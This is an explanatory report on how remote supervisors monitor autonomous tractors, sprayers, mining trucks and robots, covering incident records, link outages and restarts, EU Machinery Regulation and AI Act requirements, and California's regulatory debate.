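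Official injury data rarely show whether anyone was monitoring the machine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 records of injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020. They found 76 that seemed to involve automation and six that mentioned robots, but none that involved automated mining equipment. The lack of such cases means little unless we know how many hours that equipment worked. In most of the 76 cases, someone had accidentally switched a machine between manual and automatic or did not know which mode it was in.

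The researchers had to find these cases by searching the written descriptions, which is a poor way to learn what a supervisor was doing. They also found 61 incidents involving automated equipment in Western Australia's public database, covering 2010 to 2021. Most of the summaries they quote describe how the machine moved and what it hit, but not whether anyone in the control room was watching. According to one, a drill struck a parked vehicle and somebody then informed a supervisor. Incident forms could easily include fields for how many machines the supervisor was responsible for and which one they were looking at.

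### When the link drops

A remote supervisor can lose sight of every machine at once if the connection fails. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) covers a December 2026 report by Hexagon, which supplies positioning technology for driverless tractors. Hexagon warns that poor mobile coverage could restrict machines that depend on a constant internet connection, and calls for equipment that can process information on board and keep operating safely offline. Hexagon has a commercial interest in the subject, but FarmingUK has also reported that just 17% of farmers have a reliable mobile signal across their farms.

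A second communication link helps when the first fails. The tractor on the Kentucky farm normally uses the mobile network and can fall back on Starlink satellites. The Florida orchard had two radio networks, according to AgriTechTomorrow (2021). One was slow but highly reliable, and the other was fast enough for images but more easily disrupted by trees and foliage. A supervisor whose video has frozen should therefore still be able to tell whether the tractor has stopped.

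If every link fails, the supervisor still has the machine's plan and its record up to the last message. If the machine follows a fixed rule, as the GUSS sprayer does, the supervisor can also estimate its position. The machine should store its log and send it later so that the outage leaves no gap in the record.

Stopping a machine as soon as it loses its network connection can cause problems, even though it seems like the safest rule. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, trucks did this and frequently left their lanes as a result. On a farm, a sudden stop can leave a row half sprayed. For a slow farm machine, a better rule might be to continue to the end of the row if its own sensors can still detect people and obstacles, and to stop at once if they can't.

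### When the link comes back

In three mine incidents, the danger came when machines started moving again after a communications failure. Western Australia's mining regulator, DMIRS, investigated one of them (*Significant Incident Report No. 286*, 2021). A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two haul trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive the trucks away.

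In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system kept a protective zone around each of those vehicles. Staff then deactivated those vehicles, which removed the zones. The operators were about to climb aboard when the last zone disappeared. Both trucks then resumed their previous command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

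A truck that is waiting for its path to clear can look much like one that is safe to approach. The trucks had status lights, but the operators did not observe them. The regulator thought that earlier communication problems might have made the operators less alert to the danger. It told mines to define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

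The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) describes a similar restart. During an outage, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. As the operator was going back, the connection returned and a driverless truck began reversing towards the excavator. The collision damaged the excavator but injured nobody. The chief inspector told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. In the third case, at the Christmas Creek mine in 2019, a truck reversed into a parked one after its Wi-Fi returned, although press reports said its sensors had detected the parked truck.

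After an outage, a machine should therefore stay where it is until a person has confirmed that the area is clear. A horn alone is not enough, because it may give someone beside the machine only seconds to react. The inspectorate asked mines to consider both sounding an alarm before restarting and directly contacting the people working nearby.

This means outages cause long delays for a large fleet. If eight harvesting robots all stop and each takes two minutes to check, the last one waits 14 minutes before anyone gets to it. A farm with frequent short outages would save a lot of time if its robots could safely finish their rows without a link.

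## What do safety rules require of the supervisor and the machine?

From January 2027, EU law will require many autonomous mobile machines to show their supervisor where they are and what they are doing, and to send an alert when they need help. It does not clearly require them to report which tasks they have finished. California's main rule affecting driverless farm machinery requires an operator at the controls, so farms can generally use driverless machines only where nobody is working nearby. The rule does not cover what a supervisor must know.

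### What must a machine tell its supervisor in the EU?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Its safety requirements cover how manufacturers design and build machines. They do not limit how many machines one person supervises or how long that person works without a break, although EU countries can add their own rules to protect workers.

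Section 3.2.4 of Annex III calls the supervisor's remote link to the machine the "supervisory function". Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have one that meets these conditions:

- The information it sends must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require them to intervene.
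- It must allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- It must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- The machine must not be able to operate if the function is not active.

The regulation does not require anyone to watch continuously, which is realistic because people do this badly. To protect people without a supervisor's help, the machine must either work inside a protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles, and it must do both if the risks require it.

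A farmer could not use the supervisory function to send the harvesting robot to another row or tell it that bunch 31 is ripe. The manufacturer would presumably have to provide a separate control for changing the job.

The fourth condition means that a supervisor needs live video or a direct view, in addition to status indicators, to restart a robot remotely. Because the condition applies to every order, including the order to stop, a literal reading would prevent a supervisor whose camera had failed from stopping the machine remotely. The legislators can hardly have intended this, so manufacturers will need guidance.

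Several of the machines discussed fall partly or wholly outside these rules. The regulation excludes tractors that come under a separate EU vehicle law, but not the machinery mounted on them, so a sprayer might have to comply even when the tractor carrying it does not. A meat-cutting robot fixed to a table must meet the general requirements, but it does not need a supervisory function because it is not mobile. The regulation also exempts machinery specially designed for nuclear installations if complying could undermine nuclear safety. This exemption might cover some bolting robots.

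### Does the EU rule cover task progress?

The supervisory function covers hazards much better than task progress. The table interprets section 3.2.4 for the harvesting robot. No court has tested these interpretations because the rule does not apply yet.

| What the supervisor might want to know | Does section 3.2.4 require it? |
|---|---|
| The robot is driving along row six | Yes |
| A person is blocking its way and it needs help | Yes |
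| It is about to leave its working area | Yes, as an impending danger |
| Its gripper has jammed | Probably, as an unforeseen situation |
| It skipped bunch 31 | Not clearly |
| It will pick row seven next | Not clearly |

Whether the section covers task progress depends on how broadly courts and regulators interpret "operation". A supervisor who does not know about bunch 31 arguably lacks a complete view of the harvest. But the sentence containing that word also mentions movement and safe positioning, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of where the machine is and whether it is safe there. The section also does not mention a record of past work, so it does little to help a supervisor who takes over at noon.

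The gap is smaller for sprayers because bad spraying can itself cause harm. Where appropriate, manufacturers must design sprayers to distribute pesticide evenly, so a blocked nozzle matters under the regulation as well as to the farmer. People must also be able to monitor the spraying "from the operating positions", but it is unclear whether a remote supervisor's screen counts as one when nobody is on board.

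Some sprayers must also have a mounting where the operator can display the name of the pesticide in use. This could help someone notice the wrong chemical in the tank, but a remote supervisor would see the name only if a camera pointed at it.

### When is supervision lost?

The regulation does not define when the supervisory function is "active". The word could mean that the function is switched on, or that the supervisor is receiving information from the machine.

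The difference matters when a connection fails. Continuing to the next refill point, as the GUSS sprayer does, might be acceptable if "active" means switched on, but not if the information has to get through. Under the stricter meaning, a slow robot would also not be allowed to finish its row without a connection, and robots would stop often on farms with poor mobile coverage.

The regulation is more precise about remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a specified time. A similar limit for autonomous machines would make clear how long they may work without supervision. It could allow a signal dropout of a few seconds but not an hour of unsupervised work.

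Neither meaning requires the supervisor to be awake. EU manufacturers could add an attention check like the one on the Wilpinjong bulldozers, but section 3.2.4 does not require one.

The section would help prevent some dangerous restarts because it requires supervisors to be able to see the area around a machine when they order it to start. But this requirement does not cover machines that start moving again without a new order, as the two haul trucks in Western Australia did.

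### What did the 2026 change to the AI Act do?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight and automatic logs for "high-risk" systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor and stop it, understand its limits and avoid relying on it too much. These requirements come closer to covering task progress than section 3.2.4 does, and the logs would provide some of the missing history.

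The EU AI Act's human oversight requirements would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and the human oversight requirements are not among them.

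The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

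The AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products apply from the same day, so machinery gets no extra time. For about 18 months before then, the requirement for a supervisory function will apply without these additional ones.

The EU's main argument for the change is that two overlapping laws would burden manufacturers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment, instead of separate ones for the AI component and the whole machine. It also stresses that the EU has not abandoned the AI requirements for machines but will move them into the Machinery Regulation.

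But the amending law's introduction also contains an argument against the change. It describes the AI Act as covering risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and as complementing product laws without duplicating them. If so, manufacturers may have faced duplicate paperwork, but the safety requirements overlapped less. Workers beside these machines also have to rely on protections that the Commission has not yet written.

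The change also leaves out a duty on the farm or factory that uses the machine. The AI Act requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this duty is not among the provisions that the delegated acts must reflect. A manufacturer could therefore provide a good monitoring screen without any EU machinery rule requiring the farm to have a trained person watch it.

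The European Union also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so some software for following a robot's progress may fall outside the high-risk rules. AI meant only to assist users, improve performance or check quality for reasons unrelated to safety does not count as having a safety function. The new definition probably excludes a language model used to tell a farmer how many rows are left, or a video model used to check whether grapes reached the box.

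However, the definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The same language model might therefore qualify if a worker asks the robot whether it is safe to approach and relies on the answer.

### California requires an operator at the controls

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" when it moves under its own power. The Mendocino Voice describes an exception that lets an operator stand elsewhere on the vehicle if they can see its path and stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls, and if the vehicle moves no faster than 2 mph (3.2 km/h).

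The rule dates from the 1970s. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* explains that regulators wanted to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines.

Two attempts to change the rule have failed. In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which sets California's workplace safety rules, to let people operate automated equipment from elsewhere if they followed the manufacturer's instructions.

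Cal/OSHA, the state agency that enforces the rules, found very little safety data and recommended denying the petition. A draft decision would have set up an advisory committee, but the board denied the petition in 2019.

Monarch Tractor submitted a more detailed proposal in December 2021. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board summarises its main conditions:

1. The tractor technology would first run for 500 hours or one year with an operator on board.
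2. It would then run for another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody on board. An operator on site would receive an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle.
3. It could pass each stage only if there were no accidents, injuries or close calls.
4. The tractor would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres) of it.

The board's staff again recommended an advisory committee to discuss, among other things, how people should supervise the equipment and how a machine should restart. But Cal/OSHA still thought there was too little data, and the board rejected the petition four to three in June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). The board considered new rules premature and told its staff to follow a trial that Cal/OSHA had recently allowed Monarch to run under a temporary exemption.

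In August 2024, Cal/OSHA issued a memo that allowed driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone. The memo mattered for sprayers because farms already keep workers away during spraying. In Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, an executive at GUSS says that one person in a pickup truck beside the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop.

The memo is much less useful for harvesting robots that work alongside pickers. It also creates a problem for supervisors, who become workers in the danger zone when they walk into the row to inspect the work. The local agricultural commissioner thinks the robots' night work at the Hopland vineyard fits the empty-field exception, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this.

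### What has happened since 2024?

In November 2024, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board ordered its staff to set up an advisory committee. *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists planning how to collect data as one of the committee's goals. The committee met three times, most recently in Salinas in August 2025.

The staff then presented four options, which Agri-Pulse describes:

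- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Have Cal/OSHA approve each type of machine before sale, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rules and continue to grant exemptions case by case.

The first option would suit a small harvesting robot, but weight and speed are only part of the risk, because a light robot can still carry a blade or spray a pesticide.

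AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) says that the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation on 20 November 2025 and told the committee to find a faster solution. AEM had warned that a process modelled on the state's rules for self-driving cars could take nearly ten years. AEM opposed that approach, so it had reason to present the decision as a fresh start. Agri-Pulse reports more cautiously that the chair called the staff's report purely informational and said no decision would come soon.

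The Mendocino Voice found no item about autonomous equipment on any Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board agenda from January to August 2026. The board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* then announced an online stakeholder meeting for 1 December 2026. The notice describes it as a first meeting and does not yet list the rules that the board might change.

### Does the rule block the evidence needed to change it?

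The board wants evidence that driverless machines are safe around workers, but its rule prevents farms from operating them around workers. Shutske, a farm safety researcher, called this a "chicken & egg" problem in a presentation to the committee.

Despite this obstacle, companies can apply for an experimental exemption to collect data, although by late 2025 only Monarch had completed the process. Since 2024, farms have also been able to gather data in empty fields. Data from empty fields could show how often a machine leaves its area or loses its connection, but not how well it avoids people.

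The board's staff found almost no figures on injuries involving autonomous tractors in California or abroad, mainly because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Allowing the machines would therefore not produce the missing evidence unless someone also recorded the hours they worked and what went wrong.

Monarch's trial shows how many hours this can take. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, the company reported more than 1,300 hours without an accident, injury or close call. That sounds like a lot, but if a tractor had one accident every 430 hours on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,300 hours without one:

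chance of no accidents = e^(−1,300 ÷ 430) ≈ 0.05

The trial therefore cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, an accident rate almost as high as one every 430 hours. The 1,000 hours in Monarch's petition would be a weaker test. A tractor with one close call every 500 hours would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing both stages.

To show that accidents happen less than once every 100,000 hours, a trial would need about 300,000 hours without an accident. A hundred tractors each working 1,000 hours a year could reach that total in three years, but a trial on two farms could never reach it.

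Near misses are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. If each tractor had one every 1,000 hours, the same hundred tractors would produce about 100 reports a year. Shutske and other safety experts suggested recording near misses automatically, which would also make the data depend less on workers' willingness to report problems.

A sensible solution would be to grant several farms temporary permission at once, with an observer nearby, automatic recording and a fixed end date. The staff's second and third options contain most of these elements. With several farms taking part, the board could judge the machines on shared evidence instead of depending on one company's trial. It learned the risk of relying on a single company when Monarch laid off its workers.

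### What do industry and farmworkers' advocates argue?

Farm groups argue that the rule keeps people in dangerous jobs. A driver can be crushed when a tractor rolls over or exposed to pesticides while spraying, and a remote supervisor avoids both risks. This is a strong argument for taking the driver off the machine, but it is less relevant to pickers on foot, who may lose the protection of a driver who can see them.

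Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau also calls the situation "absurd" because similar machines already work without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides. His complaint about inconsistency seems fair. The operators of those machines could also provide evidence by reporting their hours and near misses.

Other objections concern time and money. Michael Miiller, who represented California's winegrape growers on the committee, expects that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, told the board that young companies raise enough money to last about 18 months at a time and could fail while waiting a year or more for a permit.

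Labour groups worry about what happens when the technology or the supervision fails. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* lists some of the concerns that board members relayed: a tractor might lose its connection and crush a worker, hackers might take control, eight tractors might stop at once, or the operator might need a bathroom break.

These questions are reasonable because mines have already had problems with lost connections and with controllers who could not take breaks. A rule could provide for breaks by requiring either a second trained person or a safe stop.

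Advocates also doubt that a company's own trial would reveal every problem. Two board members with union ties criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trial, according to Precision Farming Dealer. Another member, the public health researcher Laura Stock, agreed that workers on the two farms were probably afraid to speak up. If so, a record of no close calls might be partly due to workers not reporting them.

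### What do technical standards add?

Technical standards describe how to meet safety requirements in more detail than laws do. The best-known standard for autonomous farm machinery is ISO 18497. California's board staff found that its 2018 edition gave general principles but no specific benchmarks. The International Organization for Standardization replaced that edition in 2024 with a four-part version covering design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification.

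Little wants California to let machines that meet international standards work in fields with people. That would be much faster than approving each machine separately, but the standards would have to be specific. For example, a general duty to detect obstacles does not establish whether a tractor can detect a worker crouching behind a vine.

BSI, the UK's standards body, lists a draft standard for autonomous machines that work the soil, such as ploughs and mechanical weeders, in places including orchards and vineyards. It deals with significant hazards but probably wouldn't cover a grape-harvesting robot.

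The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It mostly uses "monitoring" to mean that the control system checks the robot's own speed, position or distance from people. A bolting robot could pass all these checks and still leave a bolt half tightened.

A new standard could make the EU's supervisory function more useful by defining a "complete and accurate view" of a machine's operation. It could require the screen to list unfinished tasks, work that needs checking and the next planned step. Manufacturers would then know what to display, and a supervisor could find out about bunch 31 before sending the robot to another field.
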